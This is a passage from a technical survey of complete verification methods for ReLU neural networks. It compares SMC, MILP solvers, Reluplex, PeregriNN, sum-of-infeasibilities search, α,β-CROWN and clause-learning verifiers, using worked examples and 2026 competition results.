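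SMC's advantage may not carry over to ReLU networks, mainly because the conflict clauses are long. Nearly every conflict in a ReLU query has to come from the convex solver, and shortening each clause requires more convex programs or at least a good set of multipliers. A SAT solver that is thousands of times faster than CPLEX at logic saves little time if logic is a small share of the running time.

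### Tests on ReLU networks

There seems to be no published test of SatEX against a MILP solver on ReLU queries. Several experiments have compared related solvers, though.

Katz and colleagues tried eight simple satisfiable queries on two ACAS Xu networks with a limit of four hours. Of the four general SMT solvers, Yices and MathSAT solved two queries each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it failed whenever it had to split on the phase of a neuron. Reluplex, their own solver for ReLUs, finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLUs. SMC's convex solver uses floating-point arithmetic, so only the second criticism applies to it.

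*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) reports the experiment closest to this question. Ehlers built Planet, a verifier that combines the SAT solver MiniSat with the LP solver GLPK. Unlike basic SMC, Planet also tests incomplete patterns against a relaxation. The experiment used 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network has 21 ReLUs and a layer of units that each output the largest of their four inputs.

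Ehlers ran Gurobi, a MILP solver, and Yices, a SAT-based solver, on the plain encoding and again with Planet's relaxation added as extra linear constraints. For a ReLU, this is the triangle relaxation. On the plain encoding, both solvers were too slow to be practical, and Gurobi was slower than Yices. With the extra constraints, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries, while Yices improved but remained slower than both. Good bounds thus reversed the order of the two solvers and mattered more than the choice between the two approaches.

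The comparison is uneven, as Ehlers points out, because Gurobi is a highly optimized commercial product, GLPK is not, and Yices computes exactly. Planet spent most of its time solving LPs. It took 107 seconds to prove that changing each pixel away from the image's edges by up to 8% could not make a digit classifier read a certain 3 as a 4. With a 12% limit, it timed out after four hours, and its output showed that it was learning long conflict clauses.

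*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2019) repeated the comparison on more networks. Gurobi solved a MILP encoding with bounds from Planet's relaxation. On the 500 collision queries, Planet, Reluplex and Gurobi were all extremely fast. On 188 ACAS Xu queries, Reluplex solved 79% within two hours, more than either Planet or Gurobi. A branch-and-bound method that split the input region solved 98% within one hour.

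The older methods differed more clearly on the digit classifiers, which had 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues selected the queries that Gurobi could solve within 100 seconds and gave the other solvers the same limit. Planet and Reluplex timed out on every one. This selection favours Gurobi because it excludes any query that only the others could solve, but solving none of the selected queries is still a poor result. On 81 small networks whose neurons were strongly correlated, Gurobi beat every other method.

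Planet and Reluplex again used GLPK while the other methods used Gurobi, but slower LP solving doesn't fully explain the results. On a sample of ACAS Xu queries, Planet averaged 1.5 milliseconds per case, while the branch-and-bound method that was fastest overall averaged 1.8 seconds. That method finished sooner because its better bounds and choice of splits left it with far fewer cases.

These experiments give little reason to expect SMC to beat a MILP solver on a single network. Planet has two advantages over basic SMC, its relaxation and its checks on partial patterns, but it still did no better than a MILP solver with the same bounds. However, the results are old, and none of them involves reused clauses or a property with much logical structure.

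### Newer solvers on both sides

MILP methods have changed since SatEX's tests. The 2017 version of the SMC paper cites a CPLEX web page from February 2012, and general-purpose MILP solvers have improved a good deal since then. Researchers have also developed MILP techniques specifically for verification, such as the stronger inequalities of Anderson and colleagues and the encoding of Xu and colleagues, which needs fewer binary variables. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives extra inequalities from the branch-and-bound search, much as SMC learns a clause from a failed check.

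SAT-based verifiers have in turn adopted relaxations. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and Thanhvu Nguyen, which combines clause learning with approximate bounds on the network and uses Gurobi to solve its LPs. A test of SatEX against the 2017 version of CPLEX would therefore be weak evidence of how the two approaches compare today.

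### A test that would settle the question

A fair comparison would use the same queries and the same bounds l and u for every method, and would count the time spent computing those bounds. One current solver should handle both the LPs in SMC and the complete MILP, which would remove the doubt about GLPK. Five versions would be enough to separate the effects:

- SMC with only the exact clauses for each neuron
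- SMC with the triangle inequalities added
- a MILP with separate constants u and −l for each neuron
- the same MILP with SMC's learned clauses added as inequalities
- NeuralSAT, as a current SAT-based verifier

The triangle adds nothing to a complete pattern, because the exact constraints already imply it. It can still shorten the clauses, since it limits the output of any neuron that the filter leaves out. In the three-neuron example, it would reduce the clause from check 4, "b1, or not b2, or b3", to "b1" alone, making check 5 unnecessary.

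The fourth version matters because, if the learned clauses help the MILP as much as they help SMC, they are not a reason to use SMC's loop.

The test queries should range from single networks, with no purely Boolean clauses, to controllers carrying out multi-step missions. Adding logic while keeping the network fixed would show at what point, if any, SMC starts to outperform the MILP. The set should include both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained for robustness, because the MILP method of Tjeng and colleagues is much slower on ordinarily trained ones, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out. Some queries should come in families, such as one image with many values of ε, so that the test can compare the time spent learning clauses with the time they save later.

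The comparison should also run every counterexample through the network before counting it. Bunel and colleagues had to reject several false counterexamples, some from a direct encoding in Gurobi and others from Reluplex. The comparison should report results for satisfiable and unsatisfiable queries separately, because a lucky first guess can make any method look fast on satisfiable ones.

The test should also record the number of convex programs, the length of the learned clauses and the share of time each method spends on logic, because total times alone would not explain the outcome. If SMC spends 95% of its time on convex programs, even an infinitely fast SAT solver would make it only about 5% faster.

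## Checking partial patterns with relaxations, and what current verifiers do

Basic SMC runs its convex solver only after the SAT solver has chosen a phase for every neuron. Most other complete verifiers test a pattern while many neurons are still undecided. To do this, they need some constraint on the undecided neurons. SMC's exact clauses do not provide one, but the triangle relaxation from the mixed-integer encoding can.

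### Testing a partial pattern

A verifier can test a partial pattern in four steps:

1. For each neuron with a chosen phase, include the exact constraints of that phase.
2. For each undecided neuron, include the three sides of its triangle: h ≥ 0, h ≥ t and h ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).
3. Solve the resulting LP. If it has no solution, no completion of the pattern contains a counterexample, because the triangle includes both phases of the neuron. Learn a clause that forbids the chosen phases.
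4. If the LP has a solution, run the network on the input it contains. If the output violates the property, stop. Otherwise, choose a phase for another neuron and repeat.

In the three-neuron example, suppose the query is y ≥ 3.5. Before the SAT solver chooses any phase, the triangle relaxations give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so a single LP refutes the query. Basic SMC needs at least five checks, even with the shortest possible clauses.

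For the original query y ≥ 2.5, the first LP has a solution, so the verifier has to choose phases. The bounds on t3 show that neuron 3 is always inactive, and three infeasible LPs are then enough:

| Chosen phases | Undecided | Limit on y | Learned clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 inactive | neuron 2 | h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | b1 |
| neuron 2 inactive | neuron 1 | h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | b2 |
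| neurons 1 and 2 active | none | 2x1 ≤ 2 | not b1, or not b2 |

The three clauses contradict each other, which completes the proof. A verifier that runs a test after every choice may also solve one or two feasible LPs, for a total of about five, the number that branch-and-bound needed.

Relaxations complicate clause learning because each triangle depends on the bounds l and u, which verifiers usually tighten after choosing a phase. A contradiction that uses the tighter bounds also depends on the phases used to compute them, so the clause must include those phases or it may rule out real counterexamples. The simplest safe clause includes every phase chosen so far, but it is often much longer than necessary.

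Planet, Ehlers's 2017 verifier, checks partial patterns inside a SAT solver and learns clauses from infeasible LPs. Of the early verifiers, it is the closest to SMC with a relaxation added. Several later methods are designed to extract more information from each LP, including the feasible ones.

### Repairing the solution

Suppose the query is y ≥ 1.5, which the network satisfies for inputs such as (1, 0). The first LP might return the input (0, 0) with h1 = h2 = 0.75. This point lies inside both triangles, but the network outputs 0 for that input. Planet would choose another phase, while Reluplex first tries to repair the solution.

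The simplex method repairs one broken bound at a time, and Reluplex adds a second kind of repair. If a neuron's h differs from max(0, t), Reluplex changes either h or t to restore the equality. In the example, it can raise t1 to 0.75, and simplex then shifts x1 and x2 to restore the equation t1 = x1 + x2. Doing the same for neuron 2 leads to the input (0.75, 0), where the network actually outputs 1.5, so Reluplex has found a counterexample without choosing any phases.

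Reluplex could also have lowered h1 to 0. That repair breaks y ≥ 1.5, and simplex may then raise h1 again. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) explain in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that such repairs can form a cycle that only splitting on a phase breaks. Reluplex therefore splits on a neuron after several failed repairs. Its successor, Marabou, began with the same approach and is now a general framework for testing new search methods.

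Xu, Li and colleagues apply Reluplex in *Conv-Reluplex* to image classifiers whose early layers use convolution and pooling. They pass an image through these layers, let each resulting feature change by up to δ, and run Reluplex on the remaining, fully connected layers. For one handwritten 6, no feature changes of up to 0.2 altered the classification, but changes of up to 0.3 could make the network classify the image as a 5.

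This result does not establish how robust the classifier is to changes in the image. A small change in the pixels could move a feature by more than δ, and a combination of features within δ might not correspond to any image. Conv-Reluplex handles the second problem by solving linear constraints for an image that produces the features, and it discards the counterexample if no such image exists. But these constraints limit each pixel only to the range from 0 to 1, so the image may be far from the original. The step that reverses max-pooling can also fail, because it lowers values that are too high but never raises any. If the counterexample needs a maximum of 7 and the original values are 1, 1, 5 and 6, the maximum stays at 6.

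Xu and colleagues mainly use the method to produce training images. After retraining on some of these images, the network's accuracy on others rose from 0% to 99.65%, while its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.09 percentage points. The method adds neither conflict learning nor a new way to search over phases, and the experiments cover one small network. Current verifiers can include convolution directly in the query, since it is a linear operation when the weights are fixed.

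### PeregriNN's slack penalty

Khedr and colleagues built PeregriNN in Shoukry's group, which also developed SMC. Unlike SMC, PeregriNN has no SAT solver and learns no clauses. It fixes neurons' phases one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the input, and backtracks when an LP is infeasible. It uses the LP's objective to decide which neuron to fix next.

They define the slack of a neuron as s = h − t, the amount by which its relaxed output exceeds its weighted sum. At each step, PeregriNN minimizes

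Σᵢ qᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the slack of neuron j in layer i and qᵢ is a weight for the whole layer. Minimizing a sum of nonnegative slacks tends to make many of them exactly zero, and a neuron with zero slack behaves like a properly active ReLU. PeregriNN then fixes the neuron with the largest slack in the earliest undecided layer.

The weights push the remaining slack towards that layer, so the neurons with the most slack are among those PeregriNN can fix next. Khedr and colleagues adapt this idea from the SMC paper. The prefix-based method in that paper used weighted slacks for the opposite purpose, to postpone the first violation as long as possible.

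In the example with y ≥ 1.5, the slacks of neurons 1 and 2 add up to y − 2x1. The minimum is 0, and every point that reaches it is a real counterexample. With y ≥ 2.5, the minimum is 0.5, so PeregriNN has to fix one of the two neurons.

The basic LP that Khedr and colleagues describe includes only the two lower sides of the triangle. In this example, y would have no upper limit while either neuron was undecided, so the LP could not refute y ≥ 2.5 early. To make up for this, PeregriNN uses symbolic interval analysis, a form of bound propagation that can fix the phases of more neurons or prove the property directly. It also samples random inputs at the start to look for a counterexample.

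Khedr and colleagues compared five verifiers on 300 robustness queries about digit classifiers, giving each verifier one processor core. Within 300 seconds, PeregriNN solved 206 queries, nnenum 172, Venus 159, Neurify 149 and Marabou 125. Neurify was much faster on the easiest queries, and PeregriNN took the lead only after about 150 queries.

The PeregriNN paper also tested the penalty separately on 200 of the easier queries. With time limits above about 1.2 seconds, the weighted penalty solved more queries than equal weights, which did better than no penalty. Reversing the weights, so that slack moved towards the later layers, made the results worse. Fixing the neuron with the largest slack also worked better than fixing a random one or the one with the smallest. With all its features on, PeregriNN solved nearly 130 of the queries with fewer than 25 LPs each. The slacks therefore seem useful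 for choosing phases, at least on these networks.

### The sum of infeasibilities

PeregriNN's slack measures error inexactly, because it can be positive even when a neuron is correctly inactive. At the input (−1, 0.5), neurons 1 and 2 correctly output 0, but their weighted sums are −0.5 and −1.5, so their slacks add up to 2. A point that minimizes the slack penalty therefore need not be a real counterexample.

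Wu and colleagues instead define the error of a neuron as min(h − t, h). Inside the triangle, this is 0 exactly when h = max(0, t). They add up the errors of all neurons and call the total the sum of infeasibilities. If this sum is 0 at a solution of the relaxed problem, that solution is a real counterexample.

An LP solver can't minimize this total directly, because the minimum of two linear functions is not convex. But if we choose one of the two terms for each neuron, the total becomes linear. In the example with y ≥ 1.5 and neuron 3 fixed as inactive, there are four choices:

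| Term for neuron 1 | Term for neuron 2 | Smallest total | Input that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 − t1 | h2 − t2 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| h1 − t1 | h2 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| h1 | h2 − t2 | 0 | (1, −1) |
| h1 | h2 | 1.5 | (0, 0), among others |

DeepSoI, the procedure of Wu and colleagues, searches these choices randomly. It changes some of the terms, solves the new LP, and accepts the change with a probability that is higher for lower totals. Occasionally accepting a worse total helps it escape local minima. In the example, a search starting in the last row would need to change only one term to find a counterexample.

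The LPs in this search have the same constraints but different objectives, so simplex can start each one from the previous solution. In basic SMC, testing a new pattern replaces the constraints.

DeepSoI can't easily prove that a property holds, because that requires showing that every choice of terms gives a positive total error. This is true for y ≥ 2.5, but a large network has too many choices to check. Wu and colleagues therefore run DeepSoI inside a complete search in Marabou, which still splits on phases and discards infeasible cases. They choose each split by estimating how much the neuron affects the total error. In their experiments, this significantly improved Marabou's search and outperformed other complete verifiers, including PeregriNN.

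### Bound propagation instead of LPs

The methods described so far still solve at least one LP for most partial patterns. α,β-CROWN mostly avoids LPs by computing a bound on the output directly. For the upper bound on y in the example, it works backwards through the network:

1. Start with y = h1 + h2, since neuron 3 is inactive.
2. Both weights are positive, so replace each h with the sloping upper side of its triangle, t/2 + 1. This gives y ≤ t1/2 + t2/2 + 2.
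3. Replace t1 and t2 with their definitions, which gives y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Take the largest value over the input square, which is 3.

This is the same bound the LP gave, but calculating it requires only multiplication and addition. In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for every layer.

When the weight of h is negative, an upper bound on the output requires a lower bound on h instead. The bound h ≥ αt is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the query. Computing a lower bound on y involves the same choice. With slopes of 1/2 for both neurons, y ≥ t1/2 + t2/2 = x1, which can be as low as −1. Slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that tightens the bound.

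The β in α,β-CROWN refers to multipliers for phases the search has already chosen. If neuron 1 is inactive, then −t1 ≥ 0, so adding any nonnegative multiple of −t1 to an upper bound keeps it valid. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are both inactive and the verifier needs an upper bound on t3 = x1 − 1.5. Using only the input square, the bound is −0.5. Adding −t1/2 and −t2/2 to t3 cancels x1 and lowers the bound to −1.5. These multipliers serve the same purpose as the Farkas multipliers of an LP, but α,β-CROWN also finds them by gradient steps.

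With this approach, every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is good enough, whereas an ordinary simplex run on an LP may prove nothing if it stops early. The main operations are matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform quickly, and one batch can cover many branches of the search. Simplex is harder to run in batches on a GPU because each LP follows its own sequence of steps.

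For fixed values of l and u, the propagated bound cannot be tighter than the LP's, because both use the same triangles. But according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN adjusts the bounds of the intermediate layers together with the final one, which can make the triangles smaller. When the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits on another neuron. It can make many more splits than an LP-based verifier in the same time because each one takes little computation.

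Splitting remains essential. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, uses the same kind of optimized bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of that gap comes from α,β-CROWN's other techniques, which include cutting planes and, for smaller networks, a mixed-integer solver that uses the propagated bounds.

### Clause learning with better bounds

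NeuralSAT uses this kind of fast bounding in a loop like SMC's. Its SAT solver assigns phases, but its second solver works on partial patterns and relies mainly on approximate bounds. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backtracks.

PICID takes a similar approach, but its reasoning is slower and more detailed. It connects the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou. After each choice of phase, Marabou tightens its bounds and reports any other phases the bounds imply. If CaDiCaL later needs the reason for a forced phase, Marabou returns the choices behind it as a clause. To choose the next neuron, PICID combines Marabou's heuristic with a standard SAT heuristic that favours variables from recent conflicts.

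Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks, with Marabou writing the same kind of proof as a baseline. On unsatisfiable queries that every method solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average. These are some of the totals, with a limit of 90 minutes per query:

| Verifier | ACAS Xu, satisfiable | ACAS Xu, unsatisfiable | Digits, satisfiable | Digits, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
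| Marabou with proofs | 40 | 82 | 36 | 165 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 25 | 209 |
| PICID on 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 54 | 215 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | not reported | not reported |

On the digit classifiers, PICID without parallel search solved 44 more unsatisfiable queries and 11 fewer satisfiable ones. DeepCDCL showed the same pattern when it added clause learning to Marabou. The experiment does not test PICID's learned clauses separately, so some of its gain may come from its different choice of neurons.

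NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, 25 more than PICID on 16 cores. All the tests ran on machines without GPUs, so fast bounding seems to help a lot even on ordinary processors. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's speed to its incomplete methods, meaning fast, approximate bounds. They also argue that earlier clause-learning verifiers, including NeuralSAT, either learn naive clauses or use extra solver calls to shorten them. If so, NeuralSAT's advantage here comes more from its bounds than from the quality of its clauses.

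α,β-CROWN also learns from failed branches, though it has no SAT solver. One of its components is the method from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, which turns them into inequalities. In the example with y ≥ 2.5, the branch with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive fails, because y = x1 + x2 is at most 2. SMC would record this as the clause "not b1, or b2", and the corresponding inequality is b1 ≤ b2.

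The inequality can be useful even before the verifier has chosen either phase. The mixed-integer encoding requires b1 ≥ h1/2 and b2 ≤ (t2 + 2 − h2)/2, so b1 ≤ b2 implies

h1 + h2 ≤ t2 + 2.

At the input (1, 1), the triangles alone allow y = 3, but t2 is 0 there, so the new inequality lowers the limit to 2. In a SAT solver, by contrast, the clause has no effect until b1 is true or b2 is false. A learned conflict may therefore be more useful to a verifier with a relaxation than to basic SMC.

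Elsaleh and colleagues leave the relaxation unchanged and use their stored clauses only for logical deductions. They argue that any branch-and-bound verifier could reuse clauses this way, but they tested only Marabou. A verifier with tighter bounds would probably gain less.

### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition gives a broader comparison of these methods. In 2026, its regular track had 3,373 queries on 24 benchmarks, and 13 tools took part. Each team chose between computers of equal cost, and most of them chose one with a GPU. These are the results of the tools most relevant to the comparison with SMC:

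| Tool | Main methods | Place | Queries solved | Penalized answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch-and-bound, cutting planes | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | bound propagation, branch-and-bound, MILP | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes (a kind of polytope), branch-and-bound | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning, approximate bounds | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | bound propagation, branch-and-bound, some MILP | 7 | 2,048 | 0 |
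| nnenum | exact and approximate output sets, LPs | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |

Ladner and colleagues note that GPU-based bound propagation with branch-and-bound had also led in 2025. This method now seems fairly easy to reproduce. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, finished close behind the winner.

No tool relied on a MILP solver alone, but α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright use mixed-integer solving alongside bound propagation. Neither MIPVerify nor Marabou took part. The low ranking of nnenum is weak evidence against LP-based methods, because the tool ran without a GPU and attempted only about half of the benchmarks.

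NeuralSAT performed somewhat better than its fourth place suggests. A correct answer earns 10 points, while a wrong answer, or a claimed counterexample without a valid input, loses 150. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and the other 8 on a benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers, so it scored zero on both. If those 94 queries had counted as unsolved, it would have finished third. It also proved more properties than PyRAT (1,639 compared with 1,586) and, unlike many of its competitors, runs without tuning for each benchmark.

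The gap to α,β-CROWN is still large, and it varies with the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 136 |
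| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 15 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. NeuralSAT solved 15 of the 18 queries about VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but none about the quadrotor network, which has 275 parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The quadrotor queries cover whole regions of the state space, so more of that network's neurons are likely to be undecided.

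Each query in the 3-SAT benchmark encodes a Boolean formula with up to 100 variables. Clause learning didn't let NeuralSAT solve more of them than α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright, which also solved all 100 queries. NeuralSAT's SAT solver doesn't receive the formula's clauses, because the benchmark encodes them in the network's weights. Like the SAT solver in SMC, it has to recover the logic from failed bounds.

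The winner, α,β-CROWN, also leaves some queries unsolved. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be robust and deliberately includes queries that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample now has to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If the network's output misses the target by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the organizers do not treat the property as refuted. A δ-complete solver like SMC would therefore have to run the network on each solution before reporting it, and keep searching if the solution failed. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs for unsatisfiable queries is a longer-term goal.

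The competition provides little evidence about queries with a complicated Boolean part, where SMC has the best chance of an advantage. Each specification is a list of alternatives, and each alternative is a set of conditions that must all hold, so a SAT solver can deduce very little from it. In 2026 the organizers introduced a new version of the specification language that can describe several networks, or several uses of the same network, in one query. A multi-step mission for a neural controller needs this feature. Some of the first benchmarks to require the new language were in the extended track, which NeuralSAT did not enter.
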